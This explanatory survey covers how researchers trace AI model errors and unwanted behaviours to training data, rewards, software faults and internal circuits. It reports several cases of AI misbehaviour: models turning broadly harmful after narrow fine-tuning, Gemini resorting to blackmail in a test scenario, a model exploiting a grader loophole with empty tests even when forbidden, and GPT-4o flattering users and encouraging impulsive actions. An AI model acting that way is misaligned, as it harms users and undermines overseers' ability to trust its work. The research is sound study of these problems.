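An auditor with hundreds of errors can also look for errors that the same training examples influenced. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a slice discovery method for this, InfEmbed. A full list of the training examples' influences on a test input would be as long as the training set. InfEmbed compresses each list, typically to 100 numbers, so that inputs with similar numbers have similar lists of influences. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the inputs by these numbers.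 For each group, InfEmbed returns the "opponents", which are the training examples that most increased the model's loss on that group.

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the 1,235 cases that Domino's developers had built. The table gives the share of each method's ten highest-ranked inputs that belonged to the known slice, with InfEmbed first and Domino second.

| Why the classifier did badly | Photographs | Medical images | Brain recordings |
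|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | 65%, 40% | 57%, 39% | 64%, 60% |
| Spurious signal | 55%, 45% | 62%, 60% | 65%, 55% |
| Wrong labels | 67%, 60% | 73%, 58% | 81%, 90% |

On a second benchmark, made of simple drawings, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weak spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot. But 15% of InfEmbed's reports were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

Some of the groups in real data were informative. One contained an image classifier's mistakes on both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The strongest opponents all contained a clock hand, which suggests the network confuses thin snakes with clock hands. In a collection of news articles, almost all the stories in one group were labelled "science/technology", but the model had classified them as "business". Many were about technology companies, so the labels, rather than the model, may have been wrong.

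Wang and colleagues also planted a signal (a tag, stripes or a blur) in every training hand X-ray from one stage of puberty, but not in the test images. InfEmbed found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the opponents carried the signal. However, a method that just picked training images of that class would have scored as well, because all of them carried the signal. An auditor looking at the opponents would see X-rays that share a tag, an age group and perhaps many other features.

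Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user must still work out which feature of the opponents causes the errors. They also note that InfEmbed can find only the kinds of error that occur in the test data. This fits the earlier finding that lists of influential examples did not reveal a spurious signal unless the auditor started from an image that contained it.

### Removing the examples and retraining

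The direct causal test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain the network and see whether the error goes away, but removal can have side effects. In the invented two-hospital case, removing North's 900 pneumonia films would break the link between the tag and the diagnosis, but it would also leave the network with only 100 pneumonia films. A fair test needs a control, such as removing 900 randomly chosen pneumonia films instead.

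Removing training examples works fairly well for specific facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in a language model's training data, for example by changing "Italy" to "Canada". Retraining without the ten examples that an attribution method ranked highest for each subject reduced the errors more than retraining without examples picked by simpler methods. On a larger scale, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic models from scratch without text that a classifier had flagged as dangerous information about weapons of mass destruction. Accuracy on a test of this knowledge fell by a relative 33%.

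Broad behaviours are harder to remove. Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as unsafe medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This further training on chosen examples is called fine-tuning. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They scored each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each version:

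| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The influence scores therefore carry information about cause. Removing the examples that a separate classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. But the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time without the examples thought to be most responsible. One reason is that a small fraction of the data is enough to cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all of them.

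A behaviour is overdetermined when any of several groups of training examples would produce it on its own. If there are a hundred such groups, removing one changes nothing, and a method that estimates the effect of removal will correctly give that group a score near zero. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the training data did not cause the behaviour.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) found this pattern in the company's own model, Gemini. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is fine-tuning on example responses.) The researchers studied three unwanted behaviours: expressing negative emotion when the model is repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the training responses, so they followed up only the other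 two. Both behaviours appeared when they fine-tuned a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with responses from a stronger Gemini model. They then selected 734 prompts whose responses mentioned a date and 540 whose responses involved role-play.

Dropping the date prompts had almost no effect on the model's confusion about the year, and dropping the role-play prompts had almost no effect on blackmail. But when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced only the responses with ones written by other models, the corresponding behaviour disappeared. Conversely, Gemini's responses to just those prompts, with other models' responses everywhere else, were enough to produce the behaviour.

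In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared deleting bad training examples with correcting the same examples. The training data mixed 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with an equal number of harmless conversations. When the model was trained on this data unchanged, 28.5% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting a randomly chosen quarter of the bad advice lowered this only to 26.8%, a change indistinguishable from zero across three training runs. Correcting the same quarter lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad advice lowered it to 26.3%, while correcting half lowered it to 14.1%.

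Replacement is a stronger intervention, but its result is harder to interpret. Epifano also deleted the quarter and added correct answers to new medical questions, which brought the rate down to 23.1%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from adding good advice, even when it answers different questions. A drop after replacement does not by itself prove that the replaced examples caused the behaviour.

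Unlike deleting a few examples, leaving selected tokens (words or parts of words) out of the training loss can weaken a pattern throughout the dataset. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token in bad medical advice by how much more likely fine-tuning had made it. They then fine-tuned new models with the highest-scoring tokens left out of the loss. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal number of random tokens did not change it. In the Llama model, the pattern seemed to lie more in how confidently the advice was phrased than in its medical vocabulary.

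### Where tracing breaks down

Many behaviours may not come from any small set of training examples. Epifano describes an earlier study of seven behaviours that OLMo 3 showed after fine-tuning. For six of them, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that several attribution methods ranked highest did no better than removing random ones. The earlier researchers suspected that fine-tuning had only brought out behaviours the model could already produce. If so, the cause would lie in the text the model first trained on.

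Even examples with real influence may not resemble the behaviour. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small language models on controlled selections of text to check whether "influential" examples had the properties that mattered. On average the examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods got much worse at finding the right documents as the data became more complex. Keyword search did well throughout, because the documents shared distinctive names with the questions. An auditor looking for the source of a false fact should probably try a keyword search first.

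Randomness between training runs also makes errors hard to trace, because an auditor could easily mistake the effect of a new random seed for the effect of the data unless the runs are otherwise identical. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) directly tested the effect of a single example in the first stage of a language model's training. Two runs were identical, bit for bit, up to step 199, when one of them received a different row of data. Their final weights were 44.1% as far apart as those of networks trained with different seeds. But when measured by how much the loss rises along a straight path between the two sets of weights, the difference was only 3.0% as large as between different seeds. One example can therefore move the weights a long way without leading to a very different solution.

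Scoring training examples and checking the scores takes considerable computing time even for fine-tuning. Epifano spent about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to score 13,698 examples, then ran 20 more training runs to check the ranking, which failed on held-out data. Having a language model read the examples and rate how harmful they were cost a few dollars. Correcting the 685 examples it rated most harmful reduced misalignment to 22.3%. Correcting the 685 with the highest influence scores reduced it to 25.1%, partly because 159 of them were harmless conversations. Influence scores did better than a harmfulness rating in the data of Paulo and colleagues, where every example was bad advice.

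Finally, outside auditors rarely have the training data. They could compute influences on an open model instead, but Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model worked less well for choosing which examples to remove from another model's training data. Auditors can also search public text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) matched internal features linked to misalignment against a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. It concluded that a related subject was not enough by itself to induce misalignment, and that the form and phrasing of the text also mattered. A match in public text does not establish that a company's model trained on that document, or that the model would have behaved differently without it.

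## Can strange behaviour be traced to a training reward or a software fault?

A language model can pick up a habit that nobody wrote into its training examples. Training on rewards makes high-scoring answers more probable, so a phrase that first appeared in those answers by chance can become common. Strange behaviour can also come from the software that runs the model, even if the weights have not changed.

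OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several such cases since 2025. Between them, their investigators worked out when the behaviour started, looked for the settings where it was most common, compared similar outputs with and without it, tried to reproduce it, and undid changes they suspected of causing it. Dates and comparisons narrow down the possible causes, but they usually leave rival explanations that only an experiment can rule out.

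### When the goblins appeared

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation into its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

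A jump in strange behaviour after a launch suggests that something about the new model is responsible, but it does not show what, because a launch can change the weights, instructions and settings at once. Users may also start asking about different things.

It is unclear when the habit of mentioning goblins began. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year by April 2026. If it did start earlier, GPT-5.1 amplified an existing habit. Rewards normally do this, because they can only favour a word that the model already uses occasionally, so they do not explain why the model used the word in the first place.

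### One personality with most of the mentions

Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The "Nerdy" personality's prompt asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT:

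(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly. But the concentration could have other causes. The prompt asks for playful language, which might be enough to produce the word without any special training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

The change between model versions helps to separate these explanations. PC Gamer, in *'Where the goblins came from'*, reported figures from OpenAI's chart comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2:

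| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | fell |

If the Nerdy prompt and the group of fantasy enthusiasts both stayed the same, neither can explain the 40-fold rise by itself. Something else must have changed, most likely the model. But OpenAI does not say whether it also edited the prompt between the two versions. If it did, the prompt remains a possible cause.

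Outsiders could not see this concentration. Shortly before OpenAI published its findings, users discovered that the system prompt for Codex, its programming agent, told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins unless they were clearly relevant. A post on the forum LessWrong, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, describes about an hour of trying to make several GPT models mention goblins. Asked ten times what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. The post concludes that the results count against training on human feedback as the cause and slightly favour coding personas.

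Ten answers to a question are too few to find a rare habit. If one answer in a hundred mentions a goblin, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the ten will. The tests also covered the models without a system prompt and with the Codex one, but not with the Nerdy prompt, where the habit was strongest.

### The reward that favoured creatures

OpenAI suspected that training for the personalities was making the habit stronger. Its researchers used Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, checking whether those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than those without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

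Comparing answers to the same task rules out one explanation for the higher scores, that creatures appeared mostly in tasks where all answers scored well. Chance is also unlikely. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with answers containing creatures scoring higher in 16. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, they would score higher in 16 or more about 1% of the time. Such a result would be less surprising if OpenAI had picked the most striking of many rewards, but it already had reason to suspect this one.

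The comparison does not show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about tax. Two are playful and score 0.9, and one of these mentions a goblin. The other two are plain and score 0.5. The goblin answer scores 0.9 and the other three average 0.63, even though mentioning the goblin added nothing to the score. Training still makes the goblin more common, because it raises the probability of the whole answer. The habit's spread can therefore be explained in much the same way whether the reward favoured goblins or only playful answers that happened to contain them. The distinction matters much more for repairing the reward, since a model penalised for "goblin" could pick up another playful word instead.

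The size of the advantage also matters because, if the model's total reward combined several signals, another signal could have cancelled a small preference for creatures. OpenAI reports how often the Nerdy reward favoured creatures, but not by how much, and gives no figures for the total reward. The audit therefore found a plausible mechanism but did not measure how much of the rise it caused.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

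A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only with that personality's prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the researchers tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training.

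The parallel growth across personalities suggests that the Nerdy reward was the cause, but does not prove it. A language model gives each candidate for the next word a score z, and the word's probability is proportional to eᶻ. If training adds the same amount c to the score of "goblin" in every context, the probability of this rare word is multiplied by about eᶜ in each. With c = 1.1, it about triples everywhere. Parallel growth therefore fits a change that all the personalities share. That change could have come from the Nerdy reward, but a different reward, or training data full of goblins, could have produced the same pattern.

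Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions in the released models rose about 40-fold with the Nerdy personality but only 1.6-fold with the default one. This does not directly contradict the parallel growth seen during training, because that comparison follows one model as it is trained, while this one compares two finished models. Still, the difference, which OpenAI does not explain, makes the parallel growth less convincing as evidence of how the habit spread in public use.

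Experiments on smaller models show that a habit can spread this way, but does not always. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned open models on answers that always included the word "goblin". They used one system prompt in each training run, then tested the model with others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the model Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers with that prompt and 39% with other prompts. After training with a "playful mentor" prompt, which is much closer to OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly with the training prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average with other prompts.

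On its own, that result counts against OpenAI's explanation. But when Zhao and colleagues first taught the model the goblin habit without any system prompt, then taught it again with a specialised one, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. If OpenAI's default model already had a mild goblin habit, the effects of later Nerdy training might have spread more easily.

They also trained Qwen3-4B with rewards on programming problems. The grader accepted tests that the model had written itself, a loophole that let an empty test earn full marks. After training with a prompt that described it as a programmer, the model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its answers. It did so in 53.6% when the prompt expressly forbade it. Behaviour learned from a reward can therefore spread well beyond the prompt used in training. The experiment does not show that goblins spread from the Nerdy prompt in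 OpenAI's much larger models.

### A loop through the training data

GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. This rules out the Nerdy prompt as the immediate source of those mentions. The researchers searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". They also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

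OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers reuse some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, which strengthens the habit. This would explain how a reward used only for the Nerdy personality could affect a later model without that personality. To confirm it, OpenAI would have to trace the goblin examples back to models trained with the Nerdy reward. It does not report doing so, and some examples could have come from elsewhere.

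OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The personality had accounted for two-thirds of them, so a fall was expected whatever had caused the habit. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. If goblins disappear from future models, that will not show whether the reward, the data or both had sustained the habit. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the suspected cause, so the company added the instruction to the Codex prompt. The instruction can suppress the habit without changing what the model has learned.

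The investigation suggests that the Nerdy reward is the most likely cause, particularly of the rise within the Nerdy personality. The evidence for its role outside that personality is weaker. OpenAI reports no training run in which it changed only this reward, so the cause is not established to the standard of a controlled experiment.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had investigated a more serious change in behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

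Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem. But the update contained several changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data, among others. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" once they were combined.

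One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than an honest one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the main reward has weight w and the thumbs reward has weight 1 − w, the advantage of flattery is

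0.5(1 − w) − 0.3w = 0.5 − 0.8w

At w = 0.8, flattery earns 0.14 less than the alternative, but at w = 0.5 it earns 0.10 more, even though the scores from each reward are unchanged. The two earn the same at w = 0.625, so a modest change in the weights could reverse what training encourages.

This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's evidence on memory is weaker, because the company found that memory made flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. It reports no comparison of models trained with and without each change, and no audit of the rewards like the one it later did for the goblins. The evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the thumbs reward did.

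OpenAI also says it released the update because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response.

### Software faults in Claude

In August 2025, users reported worse answers from Claude. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic attributed the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run its models, not to the models' weights.

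From 5 August, a routing fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread work across the servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. Complaints also jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a change that seemed routine. Dating the jump correctly would have led investigators to that change, which made the fault more common but came more than three weeks after the fault began.

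The second fault was a wrong setting on one type of chip, Google's TPUs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A third fault affected the step that selects the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. On TPUs, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even switching on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short piece of code that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. This let them trace the fault to how TPUs ran the operation, without explaining anything Claude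 had learned.

An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added the workaround to compensate. In August 2025, they traced the disappearance to calculations at different levels of numerical precision, which could rank different tokens as most probable. They corrected this and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a second cause, the fault in the approximate method.

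The strength of Anthropic's evidence also varies between models. Anthropic confirmed that the third fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and it had user reports consistent with the fault for Claude Opus 3. It believes some Sonnet 4 requests may have been affected, but it could not reproduce the fault on that model after extensive investigation. It reversed the change there as a precaution.

Software faults can be as hard to notice as learned habits. Three overlapping faults affecting Claude produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations.

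### Three more changes in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, had complained of declining quality since early March. Anthropic found that requests sent directly to its models were unaffected, so it could concentrate on the software around them. It identified three changes:

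- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added strict length limits for Claude's messages to the system prompt. It removed them on 20 April.

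The deletion bug took more than a week to find and confirm, partly because Anthropic's staff were using slightly different software from the public. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. To reproduce a fault, investigators need the exact version and settings in which users encountered it, which even the developer lacked at first in this case.

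Anthropic tested the length limits more directly, by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Several weeks of earlier tests had shown no decline. A small drop in one of many evaluations could be chance, although a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. Anthropic also says that the limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

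Such tests are much easier for a prompt than for a reward. An engineer can delete a line of the prompt and rerun the same model within hours, but removing a reward means training the model again.

### Undoing changes that work together

Undoing one change at a time can also give the wrong answer if the behaviour is overdetermined. Suppose OpenAI trained four versions of a model to find out what sustained the goblins. The table gives invented numbers of goblins per 10,000 responses:

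| | Creature words left in the data | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | 12 | 11 |
| **Nerdy reward removed** | 11 | 1 |

Removing only the reward or filtering only the data lowers the number from 12 to 11, so an investigator who stopped there would probably conclude that neither was responsible. Doing both, as OpenAI did, would work in this case, but it would work equally well if the reward alone were responsible.

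The changes in the GPT-4o update may have caused the flattery only in combination. If so, undoing any one of the necessary changes would remove it, and an investigator who tried only that one could mistake it for the whole cause. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named would require 2³ = 8 versions of the model, before any repeats to allow for randomness in training.

Some of those versions may already have existed. OpenAI says it often tests training adjustments separately before combining them in an update. If it had kept the separately trained models, it could have run a new sycophancy test on each without further training. That would have shown whether the thumbs reward produced flattery on its own.

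## Can an error be traced to parts inside the network?

Training data and rewards cause errors by changing a network's weights. When the network runs, the weights turn the input into a long series of internal values, called activations, and then into an output. An auditor with access to the internals can change some of these values during a run and see whether the error goes away. This is the same kind of test as painting out a hospital tag, but the edit is inside the network.

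Most of this research concerns language models. These models represent each token as a list of numbers, which each layer updates. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms the numbers for one token at a time. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

### Activation patching

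Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a network into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The researcher stores its activations.
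2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one from the clean run.

To measure the effect, the researcher can take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" in each run and calculate

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

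Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The recovery is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so patching this one activation moved the output three-quarters of the way from "Rome" to "Paris". A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the difference.

An auditor can study an error by using the failed input for the corrupted run and a similar input that the model handles correctly for the clean run. Repeating the patch at every layer and token maps where the difference between the two inputs matters. A part that does the same thing in both runs won't show up on the map, even if the output depends on it.

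A high recovery means little if the patch is too large. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that copying a whole layer, at every token of two prompts of equal length, always gives the full effect. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on that layer, so the result doesn't show which part of the layer matters.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. A well-known example involves text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with "Mary". In the published circuit, some attention heads detect the repeated name, and inhibition heads send a signal against choosing it. Name mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

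To test a circuit, researchers keep its parts running and replace the outputs of the rest of the network, for example with their averages over many prompts. If the answers stay the same, the circuit is enough to produce them. The heads in a circuit are also candidate causes of an error. An auditor can switch each one off, or restore it, to see whether the error changes.

Researchers usually judge circuits by how well they preserve a model's performance on a task. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also account for the model's mistakes. They used three sets of tasks:

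- **Names.** GPT-2 Small chose between the two names in sentences like the one above. It was wrong on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.
- **Docstring.** A four-layer model predicted the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, choosing from 14 candidates. It was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts.
- **MIB.** In six settings from a public benchmark, models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answered science questions or did subtraction.

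For the first two, they tested circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They also used three automated extraction methods. ACDC tests connections by removing them, and leaves out those that hardly affect the model's output probabilities. EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three were designed to match the model's whole output, including its errors.

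The researchers then counted how often each circuit's answer exactly matched the model's, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. If the model wrongly output "John" and the circuit output "Mary", that counted against the circuit, because it had left out whatever caused the error. For the results in the table, the researchers replaced the removed parts with averages.

| Task | Circuit | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
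|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Made by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names | ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Names | EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Names | Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstring | Made by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring | ACDC (larger of two) | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Docstring | EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The handmade names circuit kept about 96% of GPT-2 Small's average preference for the right name, so it looked excellent by the usual standard. But on most of the prompts where the model failed, the circuit got the answer right. It would therefore help an auditor explain how the model succeeds, but give almost no explanation of why it fails. The EAP-IG circuit for docstrings was an exception, reproducing errors slightly better than right answers.

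The rarity of errors explains at most part of the gap between how well circuits reproduce right and wrong answers. In one set of science questions, Gemma gave wrong answers to 38% of the examples used to build the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Giving errors half the total weight when building an ACDC circuit for names raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

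Another possibility is that the errors are mostly close calls, which matters in some settings. For Llama on the same science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. In the names task, however, the handmade circuit reproduced 94.9% of equally close right answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

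### Recovering the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then searched for parts missing from the handmade circuit. From 3,574 combinations of an attention head and a word position, they chose 63 additions to reproduce more errors without losing many right answers. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that GPT-2 Small had got wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended one 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

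Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced far fewer of the errors, between 17% and 41%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of right answers, reproduced 20%. The 63 additions therefore carried specific information about which prompts the model would get wrong.

In one error, GPT-2 Small completed the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The researchers found that the added heads passed on information about the object, here the bone, and that this altered the signal from the inhibition heads. When they patched only the altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts where the extension had newly reproduced the error.

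They also replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what those heads would have read from the word "snack". This corrected the answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test with the inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object often affected the answer through the inhibition heads, though the experiment does not show which feature of a bone matters. A second group of heads altered how the model represented the correct name, and patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

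This evidence about the causes of particular errors is unusually detailed, but the counts come from interventions on the circuits, and a quarter of the errors remain unexplained. The study traces one circuit in a small, old model, for a task with only two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues call reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

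### Sparse autoencoders

A circuit shows which parts of a network take part in a behaviour, but not what their activations represent. Single numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning, because a network can represent a concept as a pattern across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes it, an encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

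h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k, dₖ is its direction (a fixed list of numbers) and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts where it is strongest.

The label is a guess about what the feature does. To test it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation during a run:

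h′ = h + αdₖ

A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found features that were strongest in passages where an assistant points out that it is an AI. Steering the small model Qwen3-1.7B with such features made it switch to a contemplative voice, so an auditor who trusted the label would have predicted the wrong effect.

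A steering test can also fail for trivial reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an effect of exactly 0.0 for a feature that did matter. The code had pushed the feature in the wrong direction, and a later step in the network cut off the result.

### OpenAI's search for the source of broad misbehaviour

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal change responsible for emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

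The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, both before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. Then they steered the original model with each feature, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and selected the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Suppressing these features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

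The most powerful feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features were related to sarcasm. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so it could serve as an early warning.

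Steering gives causal evidence, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed. But according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), suppressing the feature almost completely removed misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI also calls steering a "blunt instrument" that sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short.

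Internal changes other than the toxic persona feature also mattered. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that weakened most during fine-tuning. The feature that weakened most is normally strongest where the assistant's reply begins. Amplifying it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

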